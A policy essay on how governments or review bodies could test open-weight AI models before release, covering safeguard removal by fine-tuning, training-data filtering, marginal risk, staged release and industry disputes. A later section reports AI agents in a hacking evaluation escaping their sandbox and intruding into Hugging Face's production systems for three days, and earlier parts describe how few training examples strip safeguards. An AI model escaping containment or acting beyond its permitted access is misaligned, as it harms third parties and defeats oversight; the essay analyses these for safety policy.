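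People keep improving an open-weight model after its release. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources similar to those of the model's original developer. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and published the modified model, an ordinary user needs no special skill to use it. The reviewer should therefore test what the best-equipped groups could do with the model, even if it is mainly worried about novices.

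Well-intentioned projects can also make an open model more dangerous. METR (2025) gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The study didn't cover such a case because OpenAI had told its outside reviewers not to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker it had assumed.

New tools are harder to foresee. Wallace and colleagues got some evidence from Perplexity's Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. Comparing it with R1 alone gives a rough idea of how much a good browsing tool adds. A review body could do this more systematically by re-testing last year's open models with this year's tools. If their hacking scores rose by 5 to 10 points, it could add a similar amount to the new model's score. This would only be a guess, since a new kind of tool might help much more than earlier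 ones did.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people could also use open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring makes such flaws harder to discover. A developer that publishes a smaller model related to its closed model should check whether attacks that work on the open model also work on the closed one.

### How long safeguards inside the weights last

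If a developer claims that its safeguards resist removal, the reviewer has to find out how much further training the safeguards can withstand. Researchers usually measure this training in steps, each of which is one small adjustment to the model's weights. The amount of text per step varies, so comparisons between studies are rough.

Most safeguards that developers add late in training fail quickly. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge resist only several hundred steps of hostile training. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that fewer than 100 training examples can undo such protections, and Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten were enough. In some of these cases, the method had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when a company adapts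 a model to its own work, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard tests often miss this.

Filtering works earlier, by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The best evidence for it comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI and AISI. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some of the models on unfiltered data and others on data without the documents that a filter had flagged for dangerous biology.

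A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents. In one version of the filter, a small language model then checked some of the rest to keep harmless biology in. The strictest version skipped this check and removed everything the search flagged, about 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models knew much less about topics relevant to biological weapons, and on one kind of test they did no better than chance. Their other abilities didn't measurably suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million pieces of text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. Training on unrelated text didn't weaken the effect of the filtering, but it quickly defeated the safeguards the researchers had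 added after the initial training.

Ten thousand steps is still a small attack. It took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which would cost less than $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more, but OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had millions of dollars. The study shows that filtering works better than the alternatives, but not that it would stop a well-funded group.

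The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes such text, made this harder. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who already has the right documents needs the model less. The researchers measured factual knowledge, not laboratory skill. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the public test they used, so they dropped many of its questions.

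Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that filters work better when they remove a whole field of science than when they target a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filters can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested specialised biology models and found that further training may restore abilities that filtering had suppressed.

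Developers have to filter data before training, so a reviewer can't request it during a 30-day review, but can ask what was removed and test how long the effect lasts. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It didn't ask them to repeat the extra training, because few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment and skill, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

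The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones. It added training data on laboratory errors, tried stronger tools in the hacking tests, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also added the troubleshooting test, whose protocols had never been online. METR reports that an earlier version of the published-protocol test had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI rejected some other requests, such as using the stronger tools in every test, because it expected little gain.

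METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. So the reviewers could check how OpenAI had measured gpt-oss, but not how close the model came to the High threshold. A review body could avoid this problem by setting its own thresholds before testing and showing them to the outside reviewers. The gpt-oss reviewers also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and METR removed one reference from its account at OpenAI's request.

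### The finding, and what 30 days allow

OpenAI limited its reviewers to suggesting changes that it could make within 14 working days, so the changes alone could take nearly three weeks. It saved some time by first trying the method on o4-mini and sending the reviewers those results. A review body should also practise on an existing open model and collect outsiders' comments before a developer submits anything. The table shows a plausible division of the work.

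| Step | Can fit into 30 days | Needs to happen at another time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the weights | Compute and record the hashes | Compare them with the published files after release |
| Test as supplied | Run existing automated tests | Write new tests and collect expert scores |
| Worst-case testing | Remove refusals and do one training run per area | Prepare training data and practise the method |
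| Compare with open models | Run the new model on the same tasks | Alter and test the best existing open models |
| Estimate later gains | Apply an allowance for better tools | Re-test older models to work out the allowance |
| Outside check | Review the results and repeat a sample | Review the method |

The K3 assessment came out a week after the model's launch. It covered only a selective set of hacking tests, which the institutes attributed to how the model was hosted. Thirty days should allow a wider set, but not a proper study of whether the model helps novices do better in a laboratory. The body would have to rely on written questions instead, which are weaker evidence.

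Money may be short as well as time. If worst-case testing cost $1 million per model, testing six models a year would take 60% of the US centre's $10 million budget. Tse and colleagues suggest reserving the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and giving those well below it a simpler evaluation. This would save a lot of money, because most open models are well below the closed frontier.

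The written finding should include the hashes, the kind of attacker the testers assumed, the time and money they spent, and the margin on each comparison. It should also list what nobody tested, so that readers don't mistake a gap in the review for a good result. For the model that scored 42%, reviewers could accurately report that testers removed its refusals, spent a stated sum on further training, and could not distinguish its performance from that of the best open model on 100 hacking tasks. They should add that the new model could be up to 18 points better and that a later open release would make the comparison outdated.

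## Choosing between full release, staged release and refusal

Even if testers can't tell a new model from the best open one on 100 hacking tasks, the body still has to decide whether the developer should publish the weights. It can approve, refuse or choose something in between. As long as review is voluntary, every decision needs the developer's agreement, so the last column of the table lists only the other people who must cooperate.

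| Decision | What it prevents | What it costs | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing | Any chance to withdraw the model later | Nobody |
| Service first, weights later | Misuse that monitoring can catch in the first months | Private use and free adaptation during those months | A hosting company, if the developer has no servers |
| Access for vetted researchers | General access, unless someone leaks the files | Staff to do the vetting, and the exclusion of people without credentials | The researchers and whoever vets them |
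| Smaller or filtered version | Publication of the strongest or most dangerous abilities | Some of the model's usefulness | Nobody |
| Delay until defences are ready | Attacks on weaknesses that defenders repair in time | Months of use, and perhaps the lead over a rival | The defenders who have to make the repairs |
| Refusal | Publication by this developer | The benefits of open weights | A government, if the developer won't comply |

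### Steps between approval and refusal

Thinking Machines used a short staged release in July 2026. It previewed Inkling-Small and planned to publish the weights only after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes a longer sequence. Selected defenders would first use the model through a service to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders could then train it further, and vetted researchers could examine its internals. A monitored public service would show what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are gone.

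The company doesn't promise that every model will reach the end of this sequence. It also hasn't worked out what evidence should allow a model to advance to the next stage, or what should stop it. A review body should write those conditions down before the first stage begins, because a developer with investors and customers needs to know what it has to show and by when.

Users can get some of the benefits of open weights while the developer keeps the weights. Tinker, a Thinking Machines product, lets them use their own data to train a model on the company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut off access. Thinking Machines claims this captures most of the benefits of openness, though it sells the service. But a hospital that can't send patient records to a supplier would not benefit.

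Letting many researchers download the weights is risky even if each one is unlikely to leak them. If each of 500 approved researchers had a 0.2% chance of leaking the files in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%. With 20 researchers, it would be about 4%. A large programme should therefore keep the files on machines that the developer controls.

Releasing only a smaller version mostly delays public access to frontier capabilities. Models small enough for consumer chips match the frontier within a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. But outsiders can still study a small model. The paper *Position* (2025) argues that frontier laboratories should have to publish small "analog" models, as a safety rule that would also help innovation. A filtered version is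 realistic only if the developer planned it before training. Otherwise the body would be asking for a new training run, which for a frontier model is close to refusing release.

A delay needs an end condition that the review body can check, such as a software maker shipping a fix. A delay "until society is ready" could last forever. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that it is more practical to ask whether a model is safe to release under current conditions and, if not, which extra safeguards would make it safe.

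Delays and refusals also carry a legal risk if competitors vote on them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law could treat a joint slowdown by AI laboratories as an agreement to restrict output. A review board might face a similar complaint if those laboratories sat on it and voted to hold back a rival's free model.

### Marginal risk as a criterion

The choice between full release, staged release and refusal depends heavily on marginal risk. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* describes marginal risk as the central idea of a December 2023 Stanford policy brief, led by Rishi Bommasani, that much of the later debate has relied on.

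How much capability a release adds depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose the new model solves 42% of a set of hacking tasks, the best open model 38%, the best closed model 60%, and a person with a search engine and ordinary tools 15%. The release then adds 27 points over the person, 4 over the best open model, and nothing over the closed model. The review body should normally use the best open model as the baseline, because attackers can already download it and so aren't limited to a search engine. The closed model is too high a baseline if its developer would notice attackers and cut them off. The body could make an exception and use the closed model if it has evidence that attackers regularly get past that model's safeguards.

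Models with equal scores can differ greatly in cost. AISI estimated that one run of a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make 11 attempts with Opus 4.5 and about 840 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far in the attack. If a new open model matched the scores of existing ones at a tenth of the price, many more people could afford to misuse it, but comparing scores alone would not show the added risk.

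Thinking Machines found no new dangerous ability when it assessed Inkling, though it called such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

A series of releases can each pass a marginal-risk test and still add up to a large increase in open models' capabilities, as OpenAI's researchers recognised in the gpt-oss study. A review body could address this by comparing every release in a given year with the same baseline. If the best open model scored 38% in January and the body allowed a total rise of 10 points, releases at 42% and 46% would pass. A release at 50% would need a full review of its absolute risk, even though it scored only 4 points more than the previous one.

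This remedy works poorly against developers outside the scheme. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that scores 50%, refusing an American model with the same score prevents little. Small steps also have an advantage, because defenders can adapt to a gradual rise more easily than to a jump. But one release can help developers produce the next. Axios reported that Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A comparison made on the day of release leaves out what other developers will later build with the model.

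If applied strictly, the criterion would let open-weight developers match existing open models but never move ahead of them. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could lead to "digital feudalism". That phrase is strong for a gap of a few months, but the complaint is fair if the rule allows no added risk. A review body should be able to approve a release that adds slight risk but large benefits.

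### Two schemes for deciding in advance

Developers can plan better if they know the likely decision before they train a model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme to help with this. They would leave most models fully open and wouldn't require developers to withdraw existing ones. The weights of a frontier model that crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without getting the weights. If no tier were safe enough, the developer would keep the weights to itself. Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without access to some models.

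The scheme has no numbered tiers or thresholds. It leaves those to government institutes such as AISI, and cites AISI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments linking a specific safety claim to its evidence. A safety case would put the burden of proof on the developer, which seems reasonable for a company near the frontier. That burden would be heavy for a non-profit laboratory, but most of its models would stay in the open tier.

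Common tiers would also stop companies from setting different risk thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous than the comparison suggests, but outsiders couldn't tell without a common test.

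The Manhattan Institute worries, by contrast, that American laboratories release too few open models. Their open releases are voluntary and follow no schedule, so businesses can't plan around the next one. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American models. The institute's *New Policy Memo* proposes giving laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases after independent evaluation. Any laboratory that claimed the protection would be bound to make those releases.

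The laboratories have a reason to want this protection. Holland & Knight's lawyers think existing law only partly covers cooperation between laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models that were already public, and Lawfare suggests they may have feared attention from regulators.

The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would qualify for the scheme, because they must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. Taking marginal risk into account probably rules out more models, since one that beats the best Chinese open model at programming is likely to be better at hacking too, unless developers learn to separate the two abilities.

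A release schedule also gives laboratories and evaluators bad incentives. If failing the evaluation excused a laboratory from publishing, a laboratory that didn't want to give a model away could submit one it expected to fail. If failing put the laboratory in breach, the evaluators would come under pressure to pass the model. Requiring the laboratory to release a substitute, such as a smaller version, within a few months would reduce both problems. But offering antitrust protection in exchange for a release schedule couldn't replace ordinary reviews, because a company that doesn't want the protection could still publish whenever it liked.

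### What a delay buys when a rival release is coming

A delay binds only one developer, so its value depends on how soon another publishes a similar model. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, on an index of overall capability. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months covered only the hacking skills of two Chinese models.

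Suppose an American developer submits an open-weight model as capable as a closed one released a month ago, and the body is considering a six-month hold. If open models trail closed ones by four months, a comparable Chinese release is due in three months. The hold would then delay the point at which anyone can download a model this capable by about three months, while delaying the developer's release by six. If the lag is seven months, the top of AISI's range, the Chinese model would arrive after six months, and the hold would delay both by six months.

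The body won't know when the rival will arrive, which lowers the expected value of a hold. If the rival is equally likely to arrive after one, three or eight months, a six-month hold delays general availability by one, three or six months, or 3.3 months on average. Using the average arrival time of four months would overstate the benefit, because the hold delays availability by at most six months even if the rival arrives after eight.

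The body could limit the developer's losses by ending the hold as soon as a comparable open model appears. It would need to test that model first, but this can take as little as a week, as it did for Kimi K3.

Three months is long enough for some useful defensive work. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. During a hold, browser makers could shorten the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it. Hospitals and power companies could use the model through a service to look for flaws in their own systems, and companies that make DNA could check whether their screening catches sequences the model suggests. Replacing old hospital equipment takes much longer, so hospitals that depend on it would still be exposed when the hold ended.

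Neither lag estimate is a forecast for a given model, and AISI warned against reading its own estimate that way. Epoch AI's figure is an average, and its scores for individual models are uncertain. Epoch AI gave the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, a closed model from the same month, scored 158.2, which is within that interval.

AISI tested only two open models, and their results varied with the task. On short hacking tasks, V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier, which wasn't the best of its time. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

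Other measurements give a wider range. Epoch AI put the lag on hacking at six to seven months in October. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and it estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Mozilla report in September gave just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch AI's index had the same bias, a measured lag of four months would actually be close to eight.

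A review body will usually hold back a model because the model is unusually good at something dangerous, and rivals may need longer than average to match it. The body can estimate that time better from news about particular rivals, such as the date Moonshot announced for publishing K3's weights, than from any average.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US expert panel, faced a similar choice over two papers. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Their papers, submitted to *Science* and *Nature*, explained how they did it. The US government, which had helped fund the research, asked the board whether the journals should publish the papers.

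The health secretary could appoint up to 25 voting members to the board, from fields such as microbiology, public health, law and national security. Officials from federal agencies took part without a vote. The board could only give advice. On 20 December 2011, the government announced the board's first recommendation, which was to publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The members later wrote that they had been unanimous.

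The journals held off publishing, and in February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The biosecurity board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions, and reversed its advice. According to its official statement, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. It said the revised papers didn't appear to enable immediate misuse. It also cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and the importance of sharing information to prepare for a pandemic. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

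Twelve of the board's 18 voters, exactly two-thirds, supported publishing Fouchier's paper. A body that required 13 votes would have withheld his methods on the same evidence. Michael Osterholm, a board member, also disputed the process, complaining to officials that they had arranged the March meeting to favour publication.

The comparison with weights fails in several ways. To use the papers, someone needed a laboratory, live virus and years of training, whereas anyone who can rent the chips can run a downloaded model the same day. Editors can take the methods out of a paper and still print a useful result, but a developer can't reliably remove one dangerous subject from finished weights. Fouchier had also described his flu results at a conference before the board gave its advice, while a developer's unreleased weights are usually still secret.

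The US government couldn't quickly set up a way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them, so by March the choice was close to all or nothing. Staged access is easier for AI, because a developer can let selected people use a model through a service without giving them the files.

### Appeals, reasons and duties after release

The biosecurity board reversed itself about 100 days after the government announced its first advice. An appeal that slow would be of little use to an open-weight developer, since a rival might publish a comparable model in the meantime. A review body could give the developer two weeks to appeal and a new panel two more weeks to answer. The panel should exclude anyone who voted on the first decision or works for a competitor. It should consider new evidence, mistakes in the testing, and whether the body followed its own rules. If a comparable open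 model appears, the body should reconsider a refusal without waiting for an appeal.

An appeal against an approval has to come before publication. The body could leave five working days between telling the developer it has approved the model and allowing the upload, so that a dissenting reviewer or a security agency could ask it to reconsider. Under voluntary review, the developer would have to agree to this pause when submitting the model.

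The body should give written reasons for every decision, including the comparison it used, its estimate of when a rival would arrive, and the evidence or safeguards that would change its mind. It should also publish the vote and any dissent. Readers could tell from the 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper that it was a much closer case than Kawaoka's, which they could not have learned from a recommendation to publish both. Sensitive test details can go in a confidential annex for the developer and the appeal panel.

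Some duties should continue after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can hardly monitor the misuse of open weights, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. A review body could reasonably ask for four more things, all of which a small non-profit laboratory could manage. The developer would publish the body's finding alongside the files, keep an address for reports of dangerous behaviour, pass on serious reports within a few days, and submit any later version that was substantially more capable.

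A host could check that uploaded files match the ones the body tested and show the finding on the download page. Hugging Face already uses Protect AI's Guardian, a scanning tool that has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open models. Such scans look for threats to the person who downloads the model, such as hidden malicious code, and don't measure what the model could do to anyone else. Hosts would therefore rely on the body to tell them about dangerous abilities. They could agree to pause downloads for a week or two when the body reports a serious new finding, then resume them unless the body confirms the danger. Without a time limit, a cautious host might never restore a model after a false alarm.

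## What open and closed developers dispute about testing

Few leading developers now reject outside testing altogether, but developers disagree about which models it should cover, who should control it and what should happen after a bad result. Many companies publish some models and sell access to others, so the documents they have signed are a better guide to their views than the labels "open" and "closed".

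### Where the companies stand

The best-known case for open models is Nvidia's letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft shepherded it. The letter argues that open weights spread AI through the economy, preserve competition and give customers control over their own systems. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but it doesn't reject testing, and it lists easier "benchmarking and evaluation" among the advantages of openness.

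Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the letter's 25 launch signatories. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds Google, OpenAI, Cohere and EleutherAI. Anthropic, Thinking Machines, Ai2 and the leading Chinese laboratories aren't on it, so the letter doesn't represent everyone who publishes weights.

Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, launched three days later, asks its members to contribute work as well as support. According to Shivam, Hugging Face is contributing a safer file format for storing models, Microsoft is contributing tools that find bugs, and Nvidia is contributing a framework for monitoring agents. These should help protect software, but none of them measures how much a new model could help an attacker. Google and OpenAI signed the letter but did not join the alliance, and Anthropic backed neither.

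The table compares the letter with two later agreements that promise some outside scrutiny, the White House Accord and the Paris call.

| Company | July letter | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | No | No |

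Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face signed both the letter and the Paris call, so a company can oppose restrictions on open weights and still accept independent testing. A missing signature is weaker evidence of a company's position, because only six companies signed the Accord and the others may never have been invited.

Z.ai signed none of the three, but its staff helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues. Under that framework, worst-case testing is a necessary step before open release, which is stricter than anything in the July letter.

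### The Hugging Face intrusion as evidence

Both sides cite the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Decoder reports that the attack began during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced refusals, on a hacking benchmark. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, an opinion newsletter, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal proxy, escaped their sandbox and spent three days inside Hugging Face's production systems.

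Supporters of open weights point out that closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped to stop it. Shivam reports that Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. Supporters of stricter rules cite the same attack as a warning about frontier models in general. Amodei named it as one of two developments that convinced him the industry had to slow down.

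The incident is strong evidence that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. But it also exposes a gap in pre-release review. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that "no models planned for upcoming release" took part in exploiting Hugging Face. A reviewer waiting for OpenAI to submit its next product might never have seen the more capable of the two models. Pre-release review is fairly well suited to preventing misuse of published weights, but it comes too late to prevent accidents inside a laboratory. To prevent those, a review body would need to inspect how developers contain their models during training and testing.

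The body would need good containment too. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Worst-case testing of an open-weight model also means turning the safeties off, so reviewers who test hacking skills this way could cause a similar accident. They should run the altered copies on machines with no route to the internet, and install any tools the model needs beforehand.

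AI Central complains that the remedies proposed since July, such as audits and incident reports, do not cover sandbox design or the rules for running sandbox tests. The complaint is partly fair, because an auditor could examine a sandbox, but only if the audit standard requires it.

The attack provides less evidence about the danger of open weights, and only indirectly, because it involved no open model. OpenAI reduced its models' refusals for a test and could stop running them when something went wrong. Once an open-weight model is as capable, anyone with enough computing power could set up the same experiment, including people who wouldn't want to stop it.

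### Whether both kinds of model should face the same test

Hassabis wants frontier models reviewed whether they are open or closed, as Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* also reports. The US framework reportedly exempts open weights. The July letter doesn't clearly support either approach. It objects to "assuming that closed systems are safer by default" and calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

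Demonstrated harm is a difficult standard to apply to published weights. If it means harm that has already happened to someone, the evidence will always come after the developer can no longer withdraw the model. If a controlled test also counts, such as one showing that a model can break into a simulated company network, the letter is compatible with pre-release review. The wording allows both readings, which may have made it easier for more than 200 companies to sign.

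thezvi, who wrote a long reply to the letter, argues that two common demands can't both be met. A law can't let anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides, and also deal with catastrophic risks. He is right if dealing with the risk means stopping a particular release. But testing without a veto can still reduce the damage, because reviewers can warn software makers and hospitals before the files come out. He also complains that opponents accuse a bill of killing open source even when it puts heavy duties on closed laboratories and none on open models.

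Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the same test", which can mean the same danger threshold or the same procedure. It seems right to apply the same threshold to both kinds of model, since the harm to a victim is the same whichever kind the attacker used, but the procedure has to differ. For a closed model, testers should try to get past the developer's monitoring and check how well the developer protects the weights from theft. For an open model, they should alter a copy and test that. The letter acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", which is why the procedures differ.

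Both sides can find something unfair in this. The open developer has to answer for what an attacker might do to its model, and the closed developer has to pay for checks on controls that the open developer doesn't run. A body could reply to both that it is testing the model in the form attackers will encounter.

### Whether openness favours defenders or attackers

The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities. When Huang shared it, he wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disputes that openness inherently favours defenders, Shivam reports.

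Known attacks don't settle the question. Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked espionage campaign had used Claude to find and exploit weaknesses, with people still involved at several stages. So attackers can misuse a closed model, but in this case the developer was able to tell the public about it. The developer of an open model could not see similar activity on someone else's server. The security company Sysdig documented JadePuffer, which it called the first ransomware operation carried out entirely by an AI agent. That case shows attackers making progress, but it would be evidence about openness only if we knew that the agent ran on an open model and that no closed model would have carried out the same attack.

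Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 is the best example on the defenders' side. A closed developer could meet much of the same need by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing its guardrails for them, but this would still leave out some victims. A company may not discover that it needs the model until it is under attack, and it may not want to send a supplier logs that contain stolen passwords. Running an open model on its own machines avoids both problems.

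But GLM 5.2 was good enough for the work even though it trailed the best closed models by several months. The example therefore supports making capable open models available to defenders more than it supports publishing the most capable ones. Shivam describes Nvidia as arguing that defenders should combine the best open and closed models.

When attackers and defenders have the same model, much depends on how quickly defenders can make repairs. If a new open model lets anyone find a certain software flaw on release day, a cloud company might repair it in two days and a hospital in 90, and each is vulnerable until then. If both get the model 30 days early through a service, the cloud company has repaired the flaw by release day and the hospital is vulnerable for 60 days. Openness could easily help the cloud company overall and hurt the hospital, so neither the open nor the closed developers'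 general claim seems right.

Anthropic's other complaint is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It argues that rivals can use large-scale distillation to cheaply copy some of a closed model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote to senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks through about 25,000 fake accounts. That is about 27 exchanges per account per day, which could pass for ordinary office use. Alibaba denied the allegations.

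The July letter calls distillation a widely used technique and asks for targeted laws against unlawful extraction. Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Anthropic loses sales when someone copies Claude's abilities, and many of the letter's signatories build or sell products based on open models that distillation may have improved. A review body can test a distilled model like any other without deciding who is right about the law. It should expect some abilities of today's closed models to turn up in open ones without the original safeguards.

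### What compliance costs small developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. AI Central makes a similar argument about audits, embedded evaluators and a legal duty of care, all of which require compliance staff.

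Suppose that complying with a review costs any developer $2 million per model. That is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion and 20% for one with $10 million. But if the smaller company spent $200 million of investors' money to train the model, the review adds only 1% to that. A fixed cost is therefore a weak objection to reviewing new frontier models but a strong one to reviewing every adaptation, since a start-up might spend less on the adaptation than on complying with the review.

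Mistral AI describes its own difficulties in a white paper on European policy, complaining that overlapping rules create "legal quagmires" and that legal uncertainty complicates contracts and customer relationships. The paper covers European business conditions in general, including the rules on employee shares, so it doesn't show what a model review would cost. It does suggest that a start-up may suffer more from not knowing what a rule requires than from paying for a test.

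The Ethical Tech Project (2026), an American non-profit, addresses this uncertainty in its ten principles for government review. They include competitive neutrality and a time limit "with a default to release", so that a slow reviewer can't hold a model back indefinitely. These principles would help small developers a good deal, because an open-ended wait would hurt them most.

A default to release when review time runs out is riskier for open weights, however. The reviewer can keep testing a closed model after launch and the developer can still act on the results, but a late result on an open model can only serve as a warning. The body could keep the default and allow itself one short extension for open models, provided it tells the developer which result it is waiting for.

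### Whether tests may be secret

Open developers usually want to see how a test works before they accept its result. Hassabis wants the body to keep its tests secret, and test questions about weapons could themselves be dangerous. Separating the rules of a review from the contents of its tests helps here, as it does with the White House framework.

The Ethical Tech Project concedes that national security demands some secrecy, but asks which models a review covers, how long it can last, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. A government could answer all five questions without publishing any test. De Mooy, who advises the project, distinguishes a process with known rules from one that relies on officials' discretion, and therefore on relationships. Small open-weight developers mostly lack the relationships that large laboratories have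 in Washington.

Keeping the tests secret can hide poor work. Interviews in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) suggest that this is a practical problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that evaluation becomes less accurate as AI systems become more complex. If specialists have this little confidence in published methods, a developer has no reason to trust an unpublished one. The body could let a few outside experts examine the secret tests under confidentiality terms and publish the experts' opinion.

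Outsiders can check a reviewer's results themselves when a model's weights are published. With a closed model, they can test only the version the developer offers, with its safeguards running.

### The "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In economics, a cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit output or keep prices up. The charge implies that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would use their joint standards to hold back rivals.

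Some evidence fits the view that the companies calling for regulation hope to burden their competitors. The three laboratories are setting up the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI themselves, and reports suggest that open-source developers may struggle to get any say in its rules. AI Central notes that the companies calling for regulation in September largely wrote the proposals, and that OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills in the same week. But the timing would also fit a company changing its mind because its own agents had just broken into another company.

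Other evidence fits less well with the charge of a cartel aimed at open models. Google and OpenAI signed a letter against restricting open weights, and Amodei's preferred regulator is a government agency that could block Anthropic's own releases. No industry body has yet delayed or refused anyone's model, so for now the charge is a prediction about how the Authority would behave.

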